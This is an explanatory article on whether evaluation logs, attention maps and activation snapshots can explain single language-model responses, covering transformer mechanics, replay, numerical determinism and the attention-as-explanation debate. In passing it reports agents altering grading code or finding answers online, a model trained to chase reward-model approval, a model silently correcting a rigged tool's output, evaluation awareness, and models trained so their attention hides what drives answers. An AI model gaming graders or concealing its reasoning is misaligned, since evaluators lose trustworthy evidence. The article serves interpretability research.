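# Attention maps and activation snapshots as explanations of single model responses

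## What is in an evaluation record, and what can be measured inside the model?

Developers, researchers and government institutes test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving them large sets of questions and scoring the replies. The evaluation record for each question contains the prompt, the response, the score, the settings and any tool calls. An evaluator who can run the model directly can also save some of the many intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word, including as attention maps and activation snapshots. Roughly, an attention map shows how strongly the model drew on each earlier piece of text when processing each later one, and an activation snapshot is a copy of the model's working state at chosen points. Researchers attach these measurements to evaluation records in the hope of explaining single responses, such as why the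 model refused a request or got a question wrong.

One example item from *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, is a short story. Hannah and Noah enter a patio, where a sweater lies in a bucket. Noah leaves. Ethan walks into a study and out again. Hannah then moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is "Where will Hannah look for the sweater?" and the expected answer is "pantry". The item imitates the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs.

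Suppose Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah leaves. Asked where Hannah will look for it, a model answers "pantry", and the grader marks it correct. The model may have tracked what Hannah knows, tracked the sweater and ignored Hannah, or repeated the last place in the story. All three give the same answer because Hannah moved the sweater herself. Asking about Noah would distinguish the first explanation from the other two, since he should look in the bucket. Success on ordinary stories is weak evidence of belief tracking in any case. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites earlier tests on stories that researchers had selected to trip models up, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's fell to zero.

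### The fields of a record

Inspect writes a log for every evaluation it runs. The UK AI Security Institute's reference page for the log format, *inspect_ai.log*, lists several dozen fields for a single item. The table groups the fields relevant to explaining a response.

| Part of the record | Contents | In the sweater item |
|---|---|---|
| Run settings | Model name, dataset, code revision, software versions, generation settings | Which model answered, and with how much randomness |
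| Input and target | The prompt and the expected answer | The story and question; "pantry" |
| Messages | The whole conversation, including instructions, tool calls and tool results | A request to reason step by step, a draft answer, a self-critique |
| Output | The final response and the reason generation stopped; token probabilities if the provider returns them | The text that ends in "pantry" |
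| Score | A value, the answer the grader extracted, the grader's explanation, any later edits | Correct |
| Events | Model calls, tool calls and errors in order of time | A handful of model calls |
| Usage and limits | Token counts, timings, any limit that halted the run | A few seconds, no limit reached |

The "explanation" in the score field is easy to misread because it explains the grade, not the model's response. In a December 2025 log on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to name the winner of a 2010 engineering award and replied that it did not have the information. A language model acting as grader wrote a five-step explanation, and all five steps concern the mismatch between the reply and the expected name, Michio Sugeno. None addresses why the model declined to answer. The model may not have stored the name, or it may have stored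 it while something else kept it out of the reply. The log's field for generation settings is empty, so a reader cannot tell from it how random the model's choice of words was.

Other gaps depend on default settings and on the company that serves the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, Inspect normally keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that precedes the answer. The institute's *Reasoning* explains that some models make the full text available and others only a summary. According to its *Model Providers*, OpenAI's reasoning content reaches the evaluator in encrypted form. *Reasoning* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject requests for token probabilities, so a record of an answer from either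 model cannot show how close the probability of "bucket" was to that of "pantry".

The log's standard fields don't include attention maps or activations. An evaluator has to collect those separately, which requires access to the model itself.

### What the text alone can establish

Much can be explained without access to the model's internals. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for log analysis, the systematic reading of an AI agent's inputs, actions and outputs. Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which one model plays an airline's customer service agent and another plays the customer. They had language models compare the logs with the expected answers, then checked each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions and eight had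 database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The logs also revealed differences between models that the scores did not. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but when customers pressed for an exception to policy, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant one. In other evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, agents had found the answers on the web or altered the code that graded them. Logs like these are often all an evaluator needs to judge whether a score was earned.

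Reading logs at scale requires automated scanners, which make errors. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched logs of cybersecurity tasks for refusals, using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but some transcripts contained clear refusals without any obvious keyword. Scanners built on language models handle varied wording better, but they sometimes report content that is not in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues advise making them cite the relevant passage and checking their labels against human ones. The guide also suggests words such as "test" and "scenario" as signals of evaluation awareness. This term means that a model represents, or says, that someone is testing it, and a word search can detect it only when the model says so.

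Kirgis and colleagues write that "only logs reveal how and why" an agent achieved its result. Their examples support the "how" well, but the "why" is a stronger claim, and they advise evaluators to avoid causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. In the sweater record, the chain of thought might include the statement that Hannah knows where she put the sweater. That statement is part of the model's output. It may have guided the final word, or the model may have been going to answer "pantry" anyway, and the stored text would be the same in both cases.

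### How a transformer arrives at the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first looks up each token in a table that it learned during training and retrieves a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the openly available model that Sahin and colleagues used for most of their work, each vector has 5,120 entries.

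The vector then passes through the model's 48 layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds the update to them. The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. Each layer consists mainly of 40 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms the vector at each token separately. The vector at the last token of the sweater question starts out representing a question mark or a formatting mark, but after the last layer it can contain information about Hannah, the bucket and the pantry.

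The model uses that final vector to compute one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to 1. Software then picks a token, using a setting called temperature. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.model* gives the range of temperature as 0 to 2, with low values favouring the most probable token and high values spreading the choice more widely. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes the next one. One run from tokens to logits is called a forward pass, and a reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 of them. For a fixed text, the numbers inside the model are the same on every run apart from small rounding differences, and chance enters when the software picks a token.

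The attention heads need a closer look, because attention maps come from them. Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector at token $i$ as the layer receives it, after a rescaling step. Each head has three learned matrices, with which it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The weight with which the head, working at token $i$, draws on token $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad j \le i,$$

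and the head's output at token $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The number $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Longer vectors tend to give larger dot products, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the softmax from putting nearly all the weight on one token for that reason alone. The index $m$ runs over token $i$ and everything before it, since these models cannot look ahead. A further learned matrix converts $z_i$ to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result. (Most models also encode the position of each token in the queries and keys, which the formula leaves out.)

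If a head at the last token could attend to only three tokens, and the scaled dot products were 2 for "pantry", 1 for "bucket" and 0 for "patio", the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head would output a blend of the three value vectors, with about two thirds of the weight on "pantry".

An attention map is the table of weights $A_{ij}$ for one head, with a row for each token $i$ and a column for each token $j$. A prompt of 60 tokens gives 1,830 weights per head, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 1,920 heads, so a full set for the sweater item would contain about 3.5 million numbers. The map does not include the value vectors $v_j$, which is one source of the dispute over whether attention explains anything.

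An activation is a vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token. Activations include the residual stream and intermediate results such as a head's output $z_i$. An activation snapshot is a set of activations saved from chosen layers and tokens of one run, such as the residual stream after layer 41 at the last token of the prompt. The 5,120 numbers in that vector are unlabeled, so someone has to interpret them.

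### Faithful and plausible explanations

An interpretation can be convincing even when it is wrong. Most readers would accept the explanation "The model answered 'pantry' because it worked out that Hannah had seen the sweater go there." Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines the two separately and notes that people can judge plausibility by comparing an explanation with the passages that human annotators marked as justifying a decision. This comparison measures agreement with human reasons, so an explanation that mentioned Hannah could easily pass even if the model had just repeated the last location.

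Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has a true account of the computation to compare an explanation with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers usually test a proxy instead, and warns that different proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts across tasks and models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still sets two requirements that seem reasonable. It treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, following earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg, and it holds that a check must be able to refute the explanation. For example, if an explanation method's output stays the same after someone replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, that output cannot describe what the model learned.

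An explanation of one response also differs from an account of how the model generally works. Sahin and colleagues give a general account of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, based on comparing pairs of stories and copying the output of one head at a time from one story's run into the other's. A group of heads mainly in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether a character's belief matched the facts, and a largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. These results are averages over 129 to 198 pairs of prompts for each variant of the comparison. If Qwen was the model in the run about Hannah's sweater, they make it likely that something similar happened there, but they do not establish it, because a mechanism that matters on average can be inactive in a particular run. Likewise, a finding about the sweater run alone may not hold for any other story.

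### Present, influential, or the reason

Claims about a single response have three levels of strength, and much of the confusion over internal measurements comes from treating evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that **the information was present**. For the sweater item, this would mean that someone could use the activations to work out where Hannah expects the sweater to be. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of refusal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. They argue that this does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may hold some other concept that affects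 both the activations and the outcome. They also point to cases where a probe is accurate but pushing the activations along the probe's direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

The next claim is that the information **influenced this response**, meaning that the answer or its probability would have changed if the information had been different. An evaluator could test this by rerunning the sweater story with activations altered to resemble those from stories in which the character missed the move, then comparing the logits of "bucket" and "pantry". Sahin and colleagues made changes of this kind to 22 heads on 72 belief prompts. The difference between the two logits moved towards the alternative answer by 20.9 more than under random changes of equal size, which multiplies the odds about a billionfold. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, a 2025 study of similar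 stories, reports that replacing a story's objects and states with random tokens altered the answer, and that copying in the residual-stream vectors for those tokens from another run brought back the answer the researchers had predicted.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish an average effect over many prompts from a counterfactual about one prompt, and they regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Anyone with access to a model can rerun it on identical text and easily measure how an edit affects that forward pass, but it is much less certain what the edit changed in terms of beliefs or locations.

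The strongest claim is that the information was **the reason for the response**. Showing that the information influenced the response is not enough to establish this. If an experimenter overwrote the activations for "pantry" with those for "attic", the answer would probably change whether the model had followed Hannah's belief, tracked the sweater's location or repeated the last location. To give the reason, an explanation must describe the information correctly and account for this answer better than competing explanations do.

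Sahin and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes derived from stories about outdated photographs and from snippets of Python code in which a copied variable keeps its old value. When applied to the belief stories, the changes from photographs moved the logit difference by 23.2, more than the changes from belief stories did, and the changes from code moved it by 15.6. The heads therefore seem to detect that a representation no longer matches the world, whether it is a belief, a photograph or a copied variable. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out further computations specific to beliefs. But an evaluator who found that these heads influenced the sweater run, and recorded that the model had reasoned about Hannah's mind, would probably be describing that influence too narrowly.

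## How are internal measurements attached to a response?

An evaluator can get the activations behind the answer "pantry" by live capture or by replay. Live capture saves them while the model writes the answer, and replay runs the stored prompt and response through the model again later. Live capture measures the run that produced the answer, but the evaluator must set it up beforehand, usually without knowing which of several thousand responses will need explaining. Replay lets the evaluator read the responses before choosing which to explain, but its measurements match the original run only if the evaluator can reconstruct exactly what the model received.

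### Capture during generation

Large evaluations usually run on an inference engine, software that serves many requests to one model at once. vLLM is among the most popular open-source engines. Ko and Chen (2026) of IBM Research note in *vLLM.hook* that current engines have limited support for extracting a model's internal states. Researchers have therefore written plug-ins to do this. One of them, vLLM-Lens, comes from the UK government and works with Inspect. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes the steps.

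When the evaluator's program sends the sweater story to the model, it includes a list of layers with the usual settings such as temperature. The plug-in attaches hooks to those layers. A hook is a small function that copies a vector as it passes a given point in the network. Because vLLM combines tokens from several requests into one forward pass, the plug-in must find the tokens from the sweater story and copy only their vectors. An error here would attach activations from another prompt to the answer about Hannah. The plug-in then moves the copies from the GPU (the processor that runs the model) to ordinary memory, compresses them without loss, and drops any for tokens past the end of the response. Inspect receives the result in the metadata of the model's output, next to the text.

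The developers' announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, reports that saving one layer at every token made generation only about 20% slower in a test with a 30-billion-parameter model. The same job took about 45 times as long with TransformerLens, an older research library, although the developers caution that they ran the comparison on the computers for which they had tuned their own tool. vLLM-Lens currently handles only the residual stream. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) describes IBM's plug-in, which can also save selected attention statistics.

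### Replay of the stored tokens

In a replay, the evaluator gives the model the stored prompt and response together and collects activations from a single forward pass. This works because the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model computes the same activations at "sweater" whether or not the rest of the answer is present. Each position predicts the next token, so the activations that produced "pantry" are at the token just before it. The activations at "pantry" itself show the model's state after it received its own answer as input.

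Several libraries can attach internal measurements to a response. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a command that runs the model on a text and returns the logits and every activation, each under a fixed name. A filter can limit which activations are kept. *NNsight and NDIF* describes NNsight, which lets researchers write an experiment once and run it on their own machine or a remote one. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect can call local models through TransformerLens or nnterp, a wrapper around NNsight.

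The model must receive the same input as before, and text that looks the same on screen may not be the same input. Four things commonly differ:

- **Weights.** A model's name does not identify them if someone has fine-tuned the model, added an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or compressed it to lower precision.
- **Tokenization.** A model might have written "pantry" as one token or as "pan" and "try". The saved text is identical, but the activations are not. Saving the token numbers themselves removes the doubt.
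- **Chat template.** This is the code that joins the messages into one text and inserts markers for each speaker's turn. It has settings of its own. The example on the PyPI page switches off a "thinking" mode in the template, and a replay with the mode left on could feed the model a different text.
- **Hidden system text.** Developers often put instructions before the conversation that readers of the transcript never see.

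Omitting the system prompt can change what a replay measures. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The published transcript leaves out a system prompt that described tool outputs as hidden from the user and told the model to report results accurately. Replaying only the visible messages would measure the model's activations without that context.

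By default, Inspect keeps only the first few raw requests to each model, which makes its logs poorly suited to replay. The UK AI Security Institute documents an option that keeps all of them. A record with only a summary of the chain of thought cannot be replayed exactly, because the model wrote its answer with the full version in its context.

Evaluators can check a replay by comparing its token probabilities with any saved from the original run. If the software always picked the most probable token, the replay should rank nearly every stored token first. A long stretch of improbable tokens suggests the wrong weights or the wrong template.

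### Rounding, batches and hardware

Even a replay with identical inputs gives slightly different numbers, because computers round and the order of additions affects the rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 as well.

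A forward pass contains billions of such additions, and their grouping depends on how many requests the GPU is processing together. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which identified changes in batch size, caused by changing server load, as the main reason that identical requests get different answers. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers of another engine, SGLang, ran prompts 50 times in random batches, and one prompt of 2,048 tokens produced 18 different outputs. A mode that fixes the grouping of the sums reduced this to one output but made the engine about 34% slower on average. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a similar mode, which is still in beta and has been tested on models including Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The mode deals only with batching, so a change of GPU can still alter the numbers.

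The effect on long responses can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. For one reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, and response length varied by about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic both figures were zero. The runs diverged where the top two tokens had nearly equal probabilities. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

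These figures overstate the danger for replay, where the text is fixed and a small error cannot change the words. They apply fully to the shortcut of rerunning only the prompt and measuring the new output, since the activations may then belong to a different response. In a true replay, rounding mainly affects readings close to a threshold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a system prompt rewarded even ones. Whether the answer was odd or even depended on small details of the prompt and on the numerics of the forward pass, and the result did not replicate on Anthropic's public interface. An evaluator can check for this sensitivity by repeating the replay at several batch sizes and seeing whether the reading changes.

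Software changes can matter more than rounding. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, notes that libraries that reimplement each model introduce numerical mismatches with the original. TransformerLens worked that way until version 3.0, released in April 2026, which wraps the original model instead (TransformerLens, 2026). According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the old loading command also adjusted the weights by default, for instance by centring those that write to the residual stream, while the new one leaves them unchanged. Such adjustments are meant to preserve the model's predictions, but they change the vectors inside it, so a probe trained on activations from one version may be inaccurate on those from the other.

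### How much there is to store

Consider a model with 80 layers, 64 attention heads per layer and residual-stream vectors of 8,192 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. Saving one vector per layer takes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 1.3 MB per token. A transcript of 10,000 tokens, which is ordinary for an agent that uses tools, takes 13 GB. The attention maps for the same transcript, one for each of 5,120 heads, take

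$$80 \times 64 \times 10{,}000^2 \times 2 \approx 1.02 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}.$$

That is about 1 TB, or half as much without the entries for later tokens, which are always zero. Doubling the length of the transcript doubles the size of the activations and quadruples the size of the attention maps. Real projects run into these limits. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that activations from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens take up about 33 TB after compression. That is 11 KB per token, compared with 16 KB per token for each layer in the example above.

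An evaluator who will keep access to the weights does not need to store most of this. A replay can regenerate it from the token IDs, which take up about 40 KB. Storing attention maps is especially wasteful, because anyone with the weights can recompute a layer's maps from the residual-stream vectors that enter it. Storage matters most when the evaluator may lose access to the model or cannot reproduce the run closely enough. In practice, people store a selection of the measurements. The table gives approximate sizes for the same 10,000-token transcript.

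| What the evaluator keeps | Approximate size | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, all tokens | 164 MB | Information that is readable only at other layers |
| One layer, 50 tokens | 0.8 MB | Anything that happens between the chosen tokens |
| One probe score per token | 20 KB | Every property except the one the probe reads |
| The 20 strongest features per token | 1.2 MB | Weak features that still affected the answer |
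| Descriptions in words of 50 activations | 100 KB | Whatever the describing model left out or got wrong |

### What a selection can miss

In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the layer they read affected what they could learn about a model. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had deliberately trained to do whatever it believed a reward model, the automated scorer used in training, would rate highly. They read its activations with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. An NLA for a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model biases. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often named the model's particular habits but did not mention the reward model. An evaluator who had saved activations only from the later layer would have had evidence of the habits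 but not of their cause.

Choosing which tokens to read carries a similar risk. In the run with the rigged tool, the NLA's descriptions referred to the answer being incorrect only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, so a snapshot from the end of the prompt would have missed this. Random samples can also miss relevant passages. If the passage takes up 40 of a response's 4,000 tokens, a random draw of 50 tokens misses it about 60% of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' 50-token samples missed suspicions of being tested that the model had written out in its response. Reading every token produces a lot of text. Their NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which would come to 5 million for the example transcript, and they consider full coverage impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens.

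Summaries also lose events. If a probe scores 499 tokens at 0.01 and one token at 0.99, the average is 0.012, which hides the spike. Keeping the maximum preserves the spike but produces more false alarms on long responses, since each extra token is another chance for a high score. Lists of top features usually rank them by strength, which is not the same as influence on the answer. To apply a better probe later, the evaluator needs the activation itself or a replay, because the old score is not enough.

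### The fields another person needs

The UK AI Security Institute's log format already covers part of the provenance of a measurement, meaning the details of where it came from. Besides the run settings, each log notes whether the evaluation code had unsaved changes. Each run of an item has a unique identifier, to which an evaluator can link a file of activations. To let someone else reproduce the measurement, the evaluator should add:

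- a checksum of the weights, any adapters, and the numerical precision
- the token numbers of the full input and response, including system text and template markers
- whether the activations come from live capture or replay, and the result of any check on the replay
- the inference engine, the batch settings, and the type and number of GPUs with their driver version, since all of these can change the arithmetic, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out for GPUs and drivers
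- the layers, the exact point within each layer, and any centring or rescaling
- the rule for selecting tokens, with the random seed if the choice was random
- the name and version of the reading tool, such as a probe or an NLA, with its training data, thresholds and sampling settings
- the readings for all selected tokens, including the uninteresting ones

Without the selection rule and the full set of readings, a reader can't judge how unusual the attached descriptions are, because the evaluator may have looked through 5,000 and attached the three most striking. It also helps if the evaluator fixes the rule before looking at the readings and can prove having done so. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose time-stamped logs that reveal any later alteration. They designed these for decisions such as approving a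 model's release, but the same method would show whether an evaluator chose the tokens before or after seeing the readings.

### When the weights are closed

Anyone with suitable hardware can take these measurements on models with open weights. Those without it can use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that runs NNsight experiments on remote GPUs. Companies that keep their weights closed typically return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. Only the developer, or someone it gives internal access, can then collect them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could study Claude because they work with Anthropic, but the trained NLAs they released are for open models.

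An outsider can still run a closed model's transcript through an open model and save the activations. These may show how the open model represents the sweater story, but they are not measurements of the closed model that produced the answer "pantry".

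## Does an attention map show what the answer was based on?

Suppose an evaluator has the weights of the model that answered "pantry" and displays one head's attention from the last token of the prompt as a heatmap, with darker shading for words that received more attention. "Pantry" is much darker than "patio". This shows that the head attended more to "pantry" from that token, but it doesn't alone show that the model based its answer on that word.

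There are good reasons to read an attention map as showing what the answer was based on. The model used these weights to combine the value vectors when it produced the answer, whereas many other explanation methods approximate the model from outside. And because only attention heads carry information between tokens, anything the final vector contains about the story must have come through them. Getting the weights takes little extra computation because the model already computes them, although fast inference software usually doesn't save them. They are also easy to display, since each weight belongs to a word that the reader can see.

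Yet a word may have a large weight and little effect on the answer, or the reverse. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how often this happens and whether it disqualifies attention as an explanation.

### The dispute over text classifiers

The argument began with older models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a running state. The networks in this study ran in both directions, so the vector at each word could reflect every other word in the text. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction, such as the probability that a film review was positive. Each text therefore had one set of attention weights, which people often displayed as the explanation for the prediction.

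Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used the gradient, which is the rate at which the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly, and leave-one-out, which is how much deleting the word changes the prediction. They compared the resulting word rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. On long film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, both figures were around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

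They also reasoned that different weights should lead to different predictions. To test this, they shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, then searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one review that the model had scored at 0.01 (clearly negative), random shuffling changed the score by a median of 0.006. The original weights emphasised "waste", while the adversarial weights emphasised "was" and left the score at 0.01. A reader shown a heatmap of the adversarial weights would have been given a different and implausible explanation of the same prediction.

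The pattern had exceptions. When the model classified a hospital patient as diabetic, changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in the notes almost decided the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, which was only whether the weights correctly ranked the importance of the inputs to the attention layer, ignoring the network's earlier processing. They removed items by setting their weights to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1 and recomputed the prediction. Removing the item with the largest weight usually affected the prediction more than removing a random item, but often neither had much effect. In one type of model, which attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight left the decision unchanged for at least 84% of the texts in each of four datasets.

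Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time, in order of attention weight, until the decision changed. This took fewer removals than a random order, but in ten of 16 models, ordering by gradients took fewer removals than ordering by weight for over half of the texts. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

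Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but disputing the adversarial weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, and Jain and Wallace had replaced them one text at a time with weights that no trained model might produce. Such replacements are also easy to find. The film reviews average 179 tokens, and the output is a single number. Changing the weights leaves that number unchanged if the changes add up to zero and their effects on the output cancel. With 179 weights, these two conditions leave 177 independent ways to vary them.

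Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran their own checks, first forcing a model to weight every word equally. On two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. They dropped those tasks because attention could hardly explain predictions that did not need it. Next, they trained a simple network that processed each word in isolation and gave it fixed attention weights from various sources. One source was a complete model they had trained to match the original model's predictions while attending to different words.

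| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes notes | F1, long film reviews | F1, single review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights helped most on these three tasks, though on a fourth, about anaemia, the adversarial weights did equally well. This suggests that the original weights contain information about which words matter. But the words that help a second model predict the label are not necessarily the words the first model relied on, so the result is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

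*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments and that neither has definitive theoretical support.

### What carries over to transformers

The shuffling result does not transfer directly to transformers. A recurrent network mixes information between words before its attention layer, so it can keep most of that information even when the attention weights are shuffled. A transformer moves information between tokens only through attention, and changing the weights in one layer also changes the queries and keys in the next.

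Changing a language model's attention scores can change its answer. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid three contradictory passwords in a long text and asked a model for the password. The model tended to give the first one. They then added an increasingly large bonus to the second password's attention scores, before the softmax. The probability of the second password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model switched its answer to it. They also took 50 mathematics problems that a model had got wrong by misreading, and boosted attention to the overlooked words. The model then solved 45 of them. They had picked both the problems and the words by hand, so the 90% is not a general success rate.

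These experiments show that attention influences the output, but not that someone can read that influence off an ordinary map, because they added the bonus to every head in every layer and pushed the attention weights away from their usual values.

The mixing of words does carry over to transformers. Jain and Wallace's best evidence for it is a comparison between their recurrent network and a simpler one, whose vector at each word depended on that word alone. On film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.65 in the simpler network and 0.37 in the recurrent one. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) argue in *Staying True to Your Word* that training a recurrent network to classify texts does not require it to preserve each word's identity in the vector at that word. A large weight on the position of "waste" is then not necessarily a weight on the word "waste". One of their remedies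 was to add the original word vector back in. A transformer's residual stream does something similar, but every layer also adds information from other tokens. By layer 30, the vector at the question mark in the sweater prompt may contain more information about the pantry than about the question mark itself.

Long inputs again allow the freedom that Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out. If a head's value vectors have 128 entries, a change to its weights leaves its output the same when it meets 129 conditions, one for each entry and one for the sum of the weights. For a 10,000-token transcript, the last row of the attention map has 10,000 weights, so at least 9,871 independent changes would leave the head's output the same, while the 60-token sweater prompt generally allows none. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) respond by isolating the effective part of the attention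 matrix. They argue that earlier formal arguments against attention are wrong, and that the effective part has a causal role in predicting the output on tasks that depend on context.

A developer could also deliberately train a model so that its attention maps conceal what its answers are based on. Tutek and Šnajder cite work in which researchers trained models to keep attention off selected words without losing accuracy. An evaluator who relies on attention maps from a developer's model has to consider this possibility, though inspecting the map by eye would not reveal it.

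### What a raw map leaves out

The most direct omission is the value vectors, since the size of a token's contribution to a head's output is its weight times the length (or norm) of its value vector. Suppose a head at the last token of the sweater prompt has the following weights:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
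| "pantry" | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| "bucket" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The heatmap would show a head that mostly ignores the story. In fact "pantry" contributes almost four times as much as the marker.

The marker in this example is an attention sink, a token that draws a lot of weight but contributes little. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, note that many response tokens give large weights to a few meaningless prompt tokens, such as the start marker and punctuation. This is useful because the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. The head can add almost nothing by giving that weight to a token with a short value vector.

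A contribution's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. One direction in the residual stream raises the logit of "pantry" relative to that of "bucket". If the contribution of 0.30 is at right angles to this direction, it does not directly affect the choice between the two words. The contribution of 0.05 from "bucket" could point the opposite way and favour "bucket". Attention weights are never negative, so a raw map cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

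Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often attention maps mislead. They removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction fell, as a reader of the map would expect. Confidence rose instead for 31% of texts in a Yelp review dataset, 28% in a news dataset and 40% of items in a test of questions about images. In one example, the model classed a review that mentions both good service and horrible garbage as negative. Raw attention could only mark both phrases as reasons for that classification.

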